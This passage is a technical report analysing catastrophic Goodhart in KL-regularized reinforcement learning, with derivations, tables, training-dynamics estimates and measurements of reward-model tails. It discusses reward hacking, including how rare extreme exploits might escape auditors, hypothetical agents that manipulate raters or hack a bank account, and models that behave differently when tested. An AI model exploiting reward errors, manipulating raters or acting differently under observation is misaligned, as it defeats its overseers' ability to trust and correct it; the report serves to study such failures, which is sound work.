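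This qualifies a remark by Kwa and colleagues that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart. It does in the strict sense, since the average reward cannot go to infinity. But a bound of $10^{12}$ still allows almost everything the theorem describes. A cap protects the designer only if it is low compared with the KL penalty or budget. A low cap also has a drawback where large values are real. Their example is a stock-trading agent, which would ignore huge gains and losses if developers clipped its reward.

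With a cap on KL divergence, we can also ask how the best policy affects true utility. The mixture argument showed only which outcomes are compatible with high reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that under the cap, true utility ends up close to its average under the base policy. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large the exploited errors are. Once the proxy reward is very large, lowering quality loses little reward while exploiting errors less often loses a lot, so the AI lowers quality to stay within the cap.

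An exact calculation, which is not in the paper, supports the paper's claim when $V$ and $X$ are independent. Let $V$ be a standard normal variable, with a cap of $10^6$ and a budget of 0.01 nats. The best policy is an exponential tilt with $\beta$ near 50,000. Among outputs below the cap, tilting by $e^{V/\beta}$ raises the average of $V$ by only $1/\beta$, and the few outputs at the cap add even less. The true gain is thus about 0.00002, although the budget allows a gain of 0.141. Nearly all the KL divergence comes from making outputs at the cap more likely, which raises the reward far more per nat.

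Independence matters for this conclusion, however. The best policy moves a probability of roughly $\varepsilon/(\alpha\ln B)$ to the cap. If $V = \ln X$, those outputs are better than average by about $\ln B$. The two logarithms cancel, and as the cap rises,

$$\text{true gain} \longrightarrow \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}.$$

For $V = -\ln X$, the limit is $-\varepsilon/\alpha$. With the budget of 0.01 nats, true utility changes by about 0.007 in one direction or the other at $B = 10^6$, and by 0.005 in the limit. This change is small, but it goes to zero only if the budget does.

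### A fixed penalty and a rising cap

Now we hold $\beta$ fixed and raise the cap. The optimum is the tilted policy, and its behavior follows from comparing pairs of outputs. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, states that the odds between two outputs under the optimum are their base odds multiplied by $e^{\text{reward gap}/\beta}$.

Apply this to outputs at the cap and ordinary outputs, which score around 1 or 2. The base odds are about $B^{-\alpha}$ and the multiplier is about $e^{B/\beta}$. While $B/\beta$ is well below $\alpha\ln B$, the optimum seldom reaches the cap. Once $B/\beta$ is well above $\alpha\ln B$, it does little else. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, the two are equal near $B = 90$. The next table gives the exact optimum on either side of that point. (These figures are an addition to the published work.)

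| Cap $B$ | Probability of scoring at the cap | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.015 | 2.5 | 0.035 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 5.7 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 27.9 | 2.1 |
| 90 | 0.38 | 46.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 198.7 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 999.8 | 13.8 |

The average reward rises twelvefold between caps of 50 and 100. In the last row, most of the remaining 2% of outputs score just below the cap, so the policy almost never produces ordinary outputs. Beyond that cap, its KL divergence grows like $\alpha\ln B$, as it does for hard selection.

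A higher penalty $\beta$ moves the crossover to a larger $B$ but doesn't prevent it. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the crossover is near $B = 19{,}800$. The slowly varying factor in a general power law shifts the crossover somewhat but cannot remove it, because $e^{B/\beta}$ outgrows every power of $B$.

This limit corresponds to the sequence in the first table with $p$ close to 1. With a fixed penalty and a very high cap, the optimal policy does not resemble the base policy, and its true utility is that of the highest-scoring outputs. If $V$ is light-tailed and independent of the error, this utility is close to the base average, consistent with the 2023 theorem on hard selection. It goes to plus infinity for $V = \ln X$ and to minus infinity for $V = -\ln X$.

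### A penalty that rises with the cap

A developer might respond by raising $\beta$ along with the cap. If $\beta$ is proportional to $B$, the multiplier $e^{B/\beta}$ stays constant, outputs at the cap remain about as rare as $B^{-\alpha}$, and the proxy gain goes to zero. With $\beta$ constant, the policy moves to the cap. Something different happens when $\beta$ grows slightly more slowly than $B$:

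$$\beta = \frac{\kappa B}{\ln B}, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

No source appears to work out this case, so the derivation and numbers are this report's own. The multiplier $e^{B/\beta} = B^{1/\kappa}$ is now a power of the cap, like the base probability $B^{-\alpha}$, so the exponents determine which dominates. Before rescaling, outputs at the cap have weight $B^{1/\kappa-\alpha}$, and ordinary outputs have weight close to 1.

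If $\kappa > 1/\alpha$, the exponent is negative. The probability of scoring at the cap is then

$$p \approx B^{1/\kappa-\alpha} \to 0,$$

and the KL divergence, which is about $p\,(\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln B - 1)$, goes to zero too. The proxy gain is about

$$pB \approx B^{\,1+1/\kappa-\alpha},$$

which goes to infinity if $\kappa < 1/(\alpha-1)$. So whenever

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} < \kappa < \frac{1}{\alpha-1},$$

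the exact optimum of the penalized objective itself has unbounded proxy reward and vanishing KL divergence. If both tails of $V$ are light, its true gain vanishes as well.

With $\alpha = 2$, the window runs from $1/2$ to 1. Taking $\kappa = 2/3$ gives $p \approx B^{-1/2}$, which is the original construction's choice $p = t^{-1/2}$ with the cap $B$ replacing the threshold $t$. Evaluating the integrals for the tilted policy confirms the approximation.

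| Cap $B$ | Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Probability of scoring at the cap | Proxy gain | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 724 | 0.0099 | 116 | 0.148 |
| $10^6$ | 48,300 | 0.0010 | 1,106 | 0.0218 |
| $10^8$ | 3.6 million | 0.00010 | 10,800 | 0.00287 |
| $10^{12}$ | 24 billion | 0.0000010 | 1.05 million | 0.00004 |

The proxy gain slightly exceeds $\sqrt{B}$ because tilting also favors outputs just below the cap. Their share shrinks slowly as $B$ grows.

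The KL penalty cancels most of this gain. In the last row, the policy gains 1.05 million and the penalty for its 0.00004 nats is about 1.03 million, which leaves a net improvement of about 25,000. In general, the net improvement is close to $\kappa/\ln B$ times the gain. This fraction is small, but the gain grows fast enough that the net improvement still goes to infinity.

The two earlier outcomes occur outside the window. When $\kappa < 1/\alpha$, the penalty is too weak and the optimum moves to the cap. When $\kappa > 1/(\alpha-1)$, the penalty is strong enough to make the proxy gain vanish. For an exact Pareto reward, the probability of scoring at the cap tends to one half at the edge $\kappa = 1/\alpha$, and the proxy gain tends to 1 at the edge $\kappa = 1/(\alpha-1)$. A slowly varying factor can change the outcome at the edges but not inside the window.

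The tail index $\alpha$ determines how closely the penalty must match the cap. With $\alpha = 1.1$, $\kappa$ can be anywhere between 0.91 and 10, but with $\alpha = 10$ it must lie between 0.100 and 0.111. In the second case, a penalty 12% above the lower bound makes the proxy gain vanish in the limit.

This gives a definite meaning to "regularized severely enough" in Corollary 1 of Kwa and colleagues, which concerns a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero. Without a cap, no penalty coefficient gives a unique optimum. Under a fixed cap, increasing the penalty drives both the KL divergence and the proxy gain to zero. The corollary describes exact optima only when the cap and the penalty rise together, with the penalty rising fast enough for the KL divergence to vanish but slowly enough to preserve the proxy gain.

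A developer can end up in the window without aiming for it. In the example with a budget of 0.01 nats and a cap of $10^6$, the implied penalty coefficient was about 50,000, which corresponds to $\kappa = 0.69$. Adjusting $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at that target would lead to the same value, provided that training found the optimum. If the target stays fixed while the cap rises, $\kappa$ falls toward $1/\alpha$, where the KL divergence no longer has to vanish. For $\kappa$ to stay inside the window while the KL divergence goes to zero, the target must shrink like a suitable power of $1/B$, up to logarithms.

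### The limits side by side

The table applies when $1 < \alpha < \infty$ and both tails of $V$ are light. "Independent" means $V$ is also independent of the error. The rows with a cap describe exact optima.

| What stays fixed and what moves | Proxy gain | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap; $p = t^{-s}$ with $0<s<1$, $t \to \infty$ | $\to \infty$ | $\to 0$ | $\to 0$ |
| No cap, $\beta$ fixed; $p = 1/2$ or $p = 1$, $t \to \infty$ | $\to \infty$ | $\to \infty$ | Depends on how $V$ and $X$ are related; $\to \pm\infty$ for $V = \pm\ln X$ |
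| No cap, budget $\varepsilon$ fixed | Unbounded | At most $\varepsilon$ | Anything the budget allows |
| Cap $B$ fixed; $\varepsilon \to 0$ or $\beta \to \infty$ | $\to 0$ | $\to 0$ | $\to 0$ |
| Budget $\varepsilon$ fixed; $B \to \infty$ | $\to \infty$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\to 0$ if independent; $\to \pm\varepsilon/\alpha$ for $V = \pm\ln X$ |
| $\beta$ fixed; $B \to \infty$ | $\to \infty$ | $\to \infty$, like $\alpha\ln B$ | $\to 0$ if independent; $\to \pm\infty$ for $V = \pm\ln X$ |
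| $\beta = \kappa B/\ln B$ with $1/\alpha < \kappa < 1/(\alpha-1)$; $B \to \infty$ | $\to \infty$ | $\to 0$ | $\to 0$ |
| $\beta = \kappa B/\ln B$ with $\kappa > 1/(\alpha-1)$; $B \to \infty$ | $\to 0$ | $\to 0$ | $\to 0$ |

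## Could a trained language model become such a policy, and would anyone notice?

Tail reweighting assumes direct control over the probability of each output. Developers lack this control over a language model and instead adjust its parameters in small steps, mostly using text the model itself has written. So a language model might be able to represent one of these policies without training ever producing it.

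### From whole texts to tokens

Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues, described earlier, settles the question of representation. A model that writes only two tokens is enough to follow its steps. (The example is an addition to the paper.)

Suppose the base policy begins 90% of its answers with "Sure" and 10% with "Well". A very high score requires "Well" followed by a high-scoring second token, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming next. The base probability of a high score is therefore $q = 10^{-5}$. To raise it to $p = 0.01$, tail reweighting makes the high-scoring text 1,000 times as likely and every other text about 1% less likely. The probability of "Well" then rises from 10% to 10.9%, and the probability of the high-scoring token after "Well" rises from 0.01% to $0.01/0.109$, or 9.2%. The probabilities of tokens after "Sure" stay the same.

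The choice of the first token contributes 0.0004 nats of KL divergence, and the choice of the second contributes 0.0587. The total, 0.0591, matches the value from the formula for $p$ and $q$.

The theorem assumes deterministic transitions, which text generation has because choosing a token only appends it to the text. The probability of a text is then the product of token probabilities that the model sets, so every distribution over texts corresponds to some policy.

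The theorem uses the average score of each text, so it still applies when scores are noisy. But the policy cannot make lucky ratings of the same text more frequent, so a heavy tail that comes only from random disagreement among raters does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

Kwa and colleagues average the KL divergence over tokens, which gives 0.0296 nats in the example. Summing is more common in theory. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the KL divergence between whole texts as a sum of per-token terms, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that developers implement it as per-token penalties. GRPO, a popular training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, divides the KL penalty by the length of the text, as the formulas in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) show.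 It also divides the reward term by that length, so the balance between reward and penalty within a text doesn't change. The proof covers both conventions because it bounds the sum.

### Prompts and random environments

A language model does not choose its prompts. In the proof, the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities, with no factor for the prompt, so the proof applies to one prompt at a time. If a single prompt has heavy-tailed rewards and occurs with positive probability, a policy can exploit that prompt without changing its behavior on the others. But rewards can also be heavy-tailed across all prompts together even if they are light-tailed for each prompt.

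Suppose the proxy reward is $S + Z$, where $S$ depends only on the prompt and is Pareto with $\alpha = 2$, and $Z$ depends on the answer and is standard normal. A histogram of rewards across all prompts would show a power law. But no policy can change $S$, so with an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats the proxy gain is at most 0.14. GRPO cancels $S$ entirely by subtracting the average reward of the answers to each prompt.

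If the reward is $S \cdot Z$ instead, so that some prompts have much larger stakes than others, the policy can concentrate its changes on the high-stakes prompts. The best gain is then $\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]}$, which is infinite for $\alpha = 2$. It grows slowly, however: a policy that ignores prompts with $S$ above a million reaches only 0.74 at 0.01 nats. A separate limit of 0.01 nats for every prompt would hold the gain to 0.28. (Both examples are additions to the published work.)

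Random transitions raise a similar problem. Suppose a trading agent can only buy or not buy a share, and its profit has a heavy tail because of the market. Reweighting whole histories would make lucky market movements more common, which the agent cannot do. It can only move probability between two actions, so if each has a finite average profit, its gain is bounded. When a single action is followed by a random outcome, the relevant tail is that of the actions' average rewards under the base policy. That tail might be heavy if the agent also chose the size of its bets. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* leaves the general case to future work.

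### Where Kwa and colleagues expect trouble

Kwa and colleagues think it more likely in general that reward and KL divergence grow together, but they list cases in which they expect true utility to end up near its starting level or lower.

In the first case, the designer maximizes a bounded function of the average reward, such as a sigmoid, together with a KL term. Both the paper and the post print a plus sign before this term, which would reward divergence from the base policy. The argument needs a minus sign:

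$$h(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $h$ increases toward an upper limit of 1. With the sign corrected, the claim has a short proof. By Theorem 1, policies can bring this objective as close to 1 as desired. Any policy within $\delta$ of 1 must have a KL divergence of at most $\delta/\beta$, because $h$ never exceeds 1. If $V$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, the true gain is then at most $\sqrt{2\delta/\beta}$, which is 0.14 for $\delta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$.

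This objective is unusual, though, because developers who bound the reward normally bound each score, not the average. Bounding the average has the same effect on gradient ascent as raising the penalty coefficient to $\beta/h'(\mathbb{E}_\pi[U])$. With a logistic $h$ and an average reward of 10, that multiplies the coefficient by about 22,000.

In the second case, developers cap the KL divergence or hold it at a target by adjusting $\beta$. Theorem 2 shows only that the true gain is bounded in this case. The claim that the gain will be close to zero is a conjecture, and the exact optima under a capped reward support it only when $V$ and $X$ are independent.

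The conjecture rests on the toy model mentioned earlier, in which an AI trades the quality of its answers against exploiting errors in the reward. One can check the argument by giving the model numbers, which the paper does not. Let $V$ be standard normal and independent of a Pareto error with $\alpha = 2$, and let the budget be 0.01 nats. Raising quality by $v$ takes $v^2/2$ nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a threshold from $q$ to $p$ takes the usual amount. At the optimum, an extra nat must add the same reward in either use, so

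$$v = \frac{\ell - \ell_0}{\Delta}, \qquad \ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \quad \ell_0 = \ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $\Delta$ is again the difference between the average rewards above and below the threshold. Without any exploitation, the budget allows a quality gain of 0.141. If the AI can exploit errors above 10, the best quality gain drops to 0.053. For errors above 100 it is 0.018, and for errors above a million it is 0.00001. So the argument is sound for independent errors, provided that the AI can actually find the severe ones.

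The last case is more general. Maximizing the penalized objective leads to very large proxy rewards, and extreme optimization of an imperfect proxy can reduce true utility if utility and error compete, for instance for limited resources. This is a risk, not a proven result about KL penalties, because it depends on whether utility and error compete.

### Why training would not stop at a small KL divergence

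*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with unreliable checkers, gives a simple model of how a KL penalty acts during training. It sorts outputs into good and bad, and splits the KL divergence into a term for the balance between the two groups and terms for shifts within each group. Penalizing the first term pulls the log-odds of a good output back toward their starting value without changing the proportions within either group.

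Apply this to outputs above and below a reward threshold, and add the pull of the reward. (This step is an addition, and it treats all outputs above the threshold as having the same average reward throughout.) In the idealized form of gradient ascent that the study uses,

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\tau} = \Delta - \beta(\ell - \ell_0), \qquad \ell = \ell_0 + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}\bigl(1 - e^{-\beta\tau}\bigr),$$

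where $\tau$ measures training time. Take $\alpha = 2$, a threshold of a million and $\beta = 10$. The log-odds must rise by 20.7 to reach $p = 0.001$, where the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, and by 27.6 to reach $p = 1/2$. They come to rest only after a rise of about 200,000. Training passes through the policy with a small KL divergence and continues until nearly every output is extreme.

Training would stop at $p = 0.001$ only if $\beta$ were about 96,500. Few developers would set $\beta$ that high by hand, but a controller that held the KL divergence at 0.02 nats would. Kwa and colleagues are therefore right to single out KL targets, which can keep a policy in a region it would otherwise leave.

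However, the controller needs an accurate measurement of KL divergence, which developers estimate from samples. In the policy with $t = 10^{12}$ from the first table, one output in a million is extreme. A batch of 2,048 outputs has no extreme outputs 99.8% of the time, so the estimate is essentially zero, and a controller with a target of 0.01 nats would lower $\beta$. When a batch does contain one, the estimate jumps to about 0.02 nats, roughly 500 times the true value.

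### Finding the extreme outputs

These equations assume that training follows the average gradient exactly. In practice, the algorithm samples outputs from the current policy and reinforces those that score well. It cannot reinforce an output it has never sampled, and the base policy produces one above the threshold about once in every $1/q$ samples.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open language model, gives a sense of scale. Each training step uses 128 prompts with 16 answers each, or 2,048 outputs. Recall the policies that achieve a proxy gain of 100 at 0.01 nats. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the base policy would produce a suitable output within about two steps. With $\alpha = 1.5$ it would take about 2,000 steps, with $\alpha = 2$ about 2.4 million, and with $\alpha = 3$ about three trillion. (These figures assume that any prompt will do.)

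Limited sampling thus effectively caps the reward. The highest of $n$ draws from a Pareto distribution is typically around $n^{1/\alpha}$, so a million draws with $\alpha = 2$ seldom go far beyond 1,000. At that threshold, tail reweighting with a KL budget of 0.01 nats raises the expected proxy reward by only about 3.1.

Even training with the exact gradient would favor less extreme outputs at first. Ordinary gradient ascent initially raises the log-odds of outputs above $t$ at a rate proportional to $q\Delta$, which is about $2/t$ for $\alpha = 2$ and so falls as $t$ grows.

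The estimate of $1/q$ draws can be too high or too low. Suppose a score of a million has a base probability of $10^{-12}$ because it requires four unusual choices, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If each choice raises the reward by itself, training can learn them in order, and about 4,000 draws suffice instead of a trillion. But during this process the policy must make the first choice almost every time, which already implies a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats. A model that found extreme outputs this way would have moved far from its base before it could return to a small KL divergence.

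Many algorithms also limit each update. With the clip range of 0.2 that *ReCo* (2026) uses for mathematical training, the incentive to make a well-scoring token more likely disappears once its probability has risen by 20% in that update. If the extreme output depends on one rare token, each wait to draw it is five sixths as long as the one before, and the waits add up to about $6/q$ draws. But the limit applies to each token separately. Over 100 tokens, increases of 20% multiply to a factor of 83 million, so drawing the extreme output once could be enough.

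Training also finds a particular text rather than the whole set of texts above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring inputs, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under their base chat model. Producing this one text 0.1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 1.3 nats, whereas raising a whole set with $q = 10^{-12}$ to the same probability requires 0.02. A model that generalizes from one text to similar ones would require an amount between the two.

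Some developers exclude rare tokens when sampling text for training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a DeepSeek model, recommends sampling only from the more probable tokens, so that training does not use extremely improbable ones as targets. This rules out an exploit that depends on a single extremely improbable token, but not a text that is rare because it combines many mildly unusual choices.

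### What an observer would see

The original blog post warned that it might be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by its actions alone. A reader objected that training would have to produce some of the extreme outputs before the model could learn to favor them. People who inspected only a few outputs by hand could overlook them, but rewards high enough to change the policy despite being so rare would be easy to catch as outliers.

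The reader allowed for one exception, in which a model wants to maximize its reward signal, works out how the reward function operates, and then produces extreme outputs that never occurred in training. The reader considered this scenario much more specific and speculative.

Kwa called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods that optimize better and are harder for people to inspect. For example, an agent might simulate situations internally without acting them out, leaving no log of rewards to check. Kwa had no particular sense that the field was moving in that direction.

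Some figures that were not part of the exchange support the reader's view. In the policy with $t = 10^6$, extreme outputs occur once in 1,000, so 87% of batches of 2,048 outputs would contain at least one, with a reward above a million, while most outputs score 1 or 2. In the policy with $t = 10^{12}$, about one batch in 490 would contain a reward above a trillion. A developer who plotted the highest reward in each batch would almost certainly notice these outputs, but one who plotted only medians would not.

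Checking behavior without the rewards is much harder. To have an even chance of seeing one extreme output, an auditor would need about 700 samples from the first policy and 700,000 from the second. Over 100 million outputs in deployment, the second policy would produce about 100 extreme ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* distinguishes a tail-reweighted policy from a deceptive AI that makes a "treacherous turn", behaving well until it can successfully act against its overseers. The two may sound alike because the policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely does something extreme. But an AI planning a coup would have its own goals, understand its situation and act when it was most likely to succeed. A tail-reweighted policy needs none of this, and the rate at which it produces extreme outputs is unrelated to the best rate for attempting a coup.

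Enough samples will reveal the tail-reweighted policy, because it responds to a given prompt with the same probabilities whether or not it is being tested. But more samples might not reveal a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently during them.

### Clipping and transforming the reward

The simplest remedy is to limit the reward to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues point to Atari researchers, who commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. With rewards in that range, the sub-Gaussian bound implies that a policy within 0.01 nats of its base can gain at most 0.14 in average reward.

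The drawback of clipping is that training ignores differences beyond the limit, as in Kwa and colleagues' stock-trading example. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one strategy earns 0.9 every day, while another earns 1 on 99% of days and loses 1,000 on the rest. The second loses an average of 9.01 per day. After clipping to the range from −1 to 1, it scores 0.98 and the safe strategy 0.9, so training would favor the losing strategy. Clipping is therefore harmful when extreme scores carry real information, though it is safer when they mostly reflect errors.

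Taking the logarithm of the reward is a gentler alternative to clipping. If $U$ is Pareto, then $\ln U$ has an exponential tail, and a KL penalty works again as long as $\beta > 1/\alpha$. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by $U^{1/\beta}$, so the original reward remains Pareto, but with index $\alpha - 1/\beta$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, the index falls to 1.5, the average of $U$ rises from 2 to 3, and the KL divergence is 0.046 nats. (This calculation is also this report's addition.) Unlike clipping, the logarithm still ranks a larger reward above a smaller one. But it makes the step from 100 to 1,000 worth the same as the step from 10 to 100, which is also wrong for a trader.

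Developers can instead change the penalty rather than the reward. The blog post suggests limiting how much more likely any action can become. Suppose outputs scoring above a million have a combined base probability of $10^{-12}$. If no text may become more than 100 times as likely, their combined probability can reach at most $10^{-10}$, and they add at most 0.0002 to the average reward. The limit has to apply to whole texts, since small increases per token multiply. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget also keeps the proxy reward bounded if the tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$. For Pareto tails, the earlier condition on the tail index applies instead.

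### KL penalties and reward limits in recent training

Shah and colleagues call KL regularization "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning for language models, but some recent training runs omit it. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, describes removing the KL term as common practice and reports that doing so caused no over-optimization or instability. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the term because the model being trained and the reference model did not fit into GPU memory together. The runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) have no KL term either. DeepSeek's developers keep one but vary its strength by subject, and they found that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

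When papers keep the penalty, they often give it a tiny coefficient. *ReCo* and *Focal Reward* (2026), which scores answers against written criteria, both set it to 0.001. *ReCo* rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. If the penalty applied directly to these rewards, the optimal policy would multiply the base policy's odds of any accepted answer over any rejected one by $e^{1000}$. A penalty this weak may steady training, but it does little to keep the optimum near the base policy.

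In other cases, the KL term measures distance from a recent policy instead of the base policy. *ReNCE* (2026) adjusts its KL coefficient to hold a target of 0.01 nats from the policy before the latest update. Many small updates can still move the policy far from the base policy. If each of 500 updates shifted a normally distributed quantity in the same direction by the most that 0.01 nats allows, the total shift would be 71 standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the base policy would be 2,500 nats. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise penalizes distance from the policy that generated the latest data. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward was a rare one at the end. This is evidence that a KL term stabilizes training, but it doesn't show that the term protects against errors in the reward.

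The implementation can also change the penalty. Shah and colleagues show that one common estimate of KL divergence, when added directly to the training loss, has an average gradient of zero, so it doesn't systematically move the policy toward the base policy. Another estimate, used in GRPO, gives a biased gradient. Their formula implies that, for each token, this is the gradient of the reversed divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, though this reading and the figures that follow are this report's additions. Suppose a single token decides whether the output is extreme, and training raises its probability from $q = 10^{-8}$ to $p = 0.01$. The reversed divergence is then 0.010 nats, compared with 0.128 in the usual direction. It stays close to $p$ however small $q$ is, so even a light-tailed reward with no upper limit could grow without bound while the penalty vanished. DeepSeek's developers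 correct the bias by reweighting the estimate.

In most of this work, bounded rewards make clipping unnecessary. The Nemotron 3.5 runs reward the share of required criteria that an answer meets, minus deductions, and give −0.25 for trying to reach the backend of the training environment. *Aryabhata 2* multiplies an accuracy score by a format score. DeepSeek's developers score reasoning and agent tasks with fixed rules, and general tasks with a model that applies written criteria. Theoretical work often assumes bounded rewards too. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves its guarantees for true rewards between 0 and 1. A model can still exploit errors in a bounded reward, but the bound limits how much it can gain from any one of them.

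GRPO provides some further protection when it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. In a group of 16, an outlier's normalized score is then at most $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, however high its raw score. This limits how strongly training reinforces each extreme output but not how often, so an exploit that the model finds repeatedly can still come to dominate its outputs. *Olmo 3*, *Aryabhata 2* and *DeepSeek-V3.2* all omit the division, though this matters less when rewards are bounded.

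Kwa and colleagues were more concerned about rewards with no natural limit. In their blog post, they mention agents that exploit a physics simulator to produce values thousands of times higher than normal, and models that manipulate a rater into writing down an enormous number. They also imagine an autonomous agent trained to maximize its expected wealth, whose best policy includes a tiny chance of ending up with more than $10^{100}$ dollars by hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation.

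## Has this been seen in reward models or in training?

Researchers have measured the tails of several reward models, and one group has trained a language model on rewards it deliberately made heavy-tailed. In the training experiments, the policy moves far from its base and its outputs eventually get worse. None of these experiments shows the proxy reward rising sharply while the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

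### The tails of two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models in 2024: a small OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens. They also had a chat model, Llama 7B-chat, write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling. The chat model's texts matter more because the theorem concerns rewards under the base policy, and random tokens are not a realistic base policy.

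They used two standard tools to judge the tails. One is the quantile-quantile (Q-Q) plot, which plots the sorted data against the values expected at the same ranks from a reference distribution. If the data follow that distribution, the points form a straight line. When the reference distribution is exponential, the line stays straight or bends downward at the upper end if the data have a light tail, and keeps getting steeper if they have a heavy one.

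The Hill estimator looks only at the largest values. Sort the data so that $x_{(1)} \ge x_{(2)} \ge \dots$, choose a number $k$, and compute

$$H_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the tail is Pareto, these logarithms behave like draws from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$, so $H_k$ estimates $1/\alpha$. In practice, one plots $H_k$ against $k$ and looks for a range where it stays level.

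The small model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for the chat model's texts did too, apart from a longer tail on the low side. Their exponential Q-Q plot bent downward and their Hill estimate never stabilized, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards were light-tailed.

Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the exponential Q-Q plot contained an outlier. The Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. If 0.20 is accurate, the tail index is $\alpha = 5$, and the tail is heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

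However, normally distributed data can also produce an estimate of about 0.20. For a standard normal variable, the estimate is about 0.21 when it uses the top 5% of values, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. So 0.20 suggests a power law only if the estimate stays near that value as the top fraction shrinks. The estimate also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which is arbitrary. Adding 10 points to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it would lower the 0.21 to 0.035.

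The outlier doesn't settle the matter either. With $\alpha = 5$, the largest of 30,000 draws from an exact Pareto distribution typically lies about 20 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4 for a normal distribution. One extreme point is roughly what such a tail would produce, but a single odd input could produce it too. (The calculations in this and the preceding paragraph are additions to the paper.)

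### What samples can miss

Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs that Starling scores highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.026. (The paper's printed subtraction, 2.2377 − 0.3329, would give a gain of 0.019. The stated gain is correct if the base reward is −0.3329.)

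This is a very small gain for 13.35 nats. At the same KL divergence, a policy could keep only the best one in 630,000 of the base policy's outputs. A text as improbable as the one Kwa and colleagues found would have to score over 1,300 points above average to gain one point per nat. But their search covered only a small part of the possible inputs, and they say they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations.

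The 16,000 sampled texts cannot rule it out either. An output that the base policy produces once in 5,300 attempts has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 16,000. The policies in the theorem rely on far rarer outputs. In the earlier example with $\alpha = 2$, a proxy gain of 100 at 0.01 nats requires outputs that occur about twice in ten billion attempts. The chance of finding one among 16,000 texts is about three in a million.

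Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, found the same problem when correcting automated judges. A judge can agree with experts on a model's typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones, which training then makes common. In their experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, correcting the judge with expert labels on ordinary samples did not fix the problem, but using labels on a sample weighted toward rarer outputs reduced it.

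One can also measure only the reward, not the error, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier proves it if the lower tail of true utility is also light. If that tail is heavy, an output can have an ordinary score and a huge error. For example, an output worth −1,000 that scores 0 has an error of 1,000. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that light-tailed rewards can conceal heavy-tailed errors but don't expect this in practice.

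### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, sampled 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and scored them with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For every prompt, the score distribution had its longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The most skewed distribution, from a creative-writing prompt, had an excess kurtosis of 1.19, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 6 for an exponential one.

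This large model stood in for human judgment in their study, so the measurements are better evidence about true utility than about a proxy's error. They cover only four prompts, but they fit the assumption that the upper tail of true utility is light. The lower tail, which limits how far true utility can fall at a small KL divergence, is longer.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, computed Hill estimates for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each and found that they varied widely. These estimates do not bear on the theorem, because they were computed by scaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and then applying the estimator to the distance from the maximum. A "heavy tail" in this sense means that many answers score close to the maximum.

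### Training on rewards with heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues took a more direct approach in an April 2026 paper, revised in August. They acknowledge that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy themselves and compared KL and Rényi penalties.

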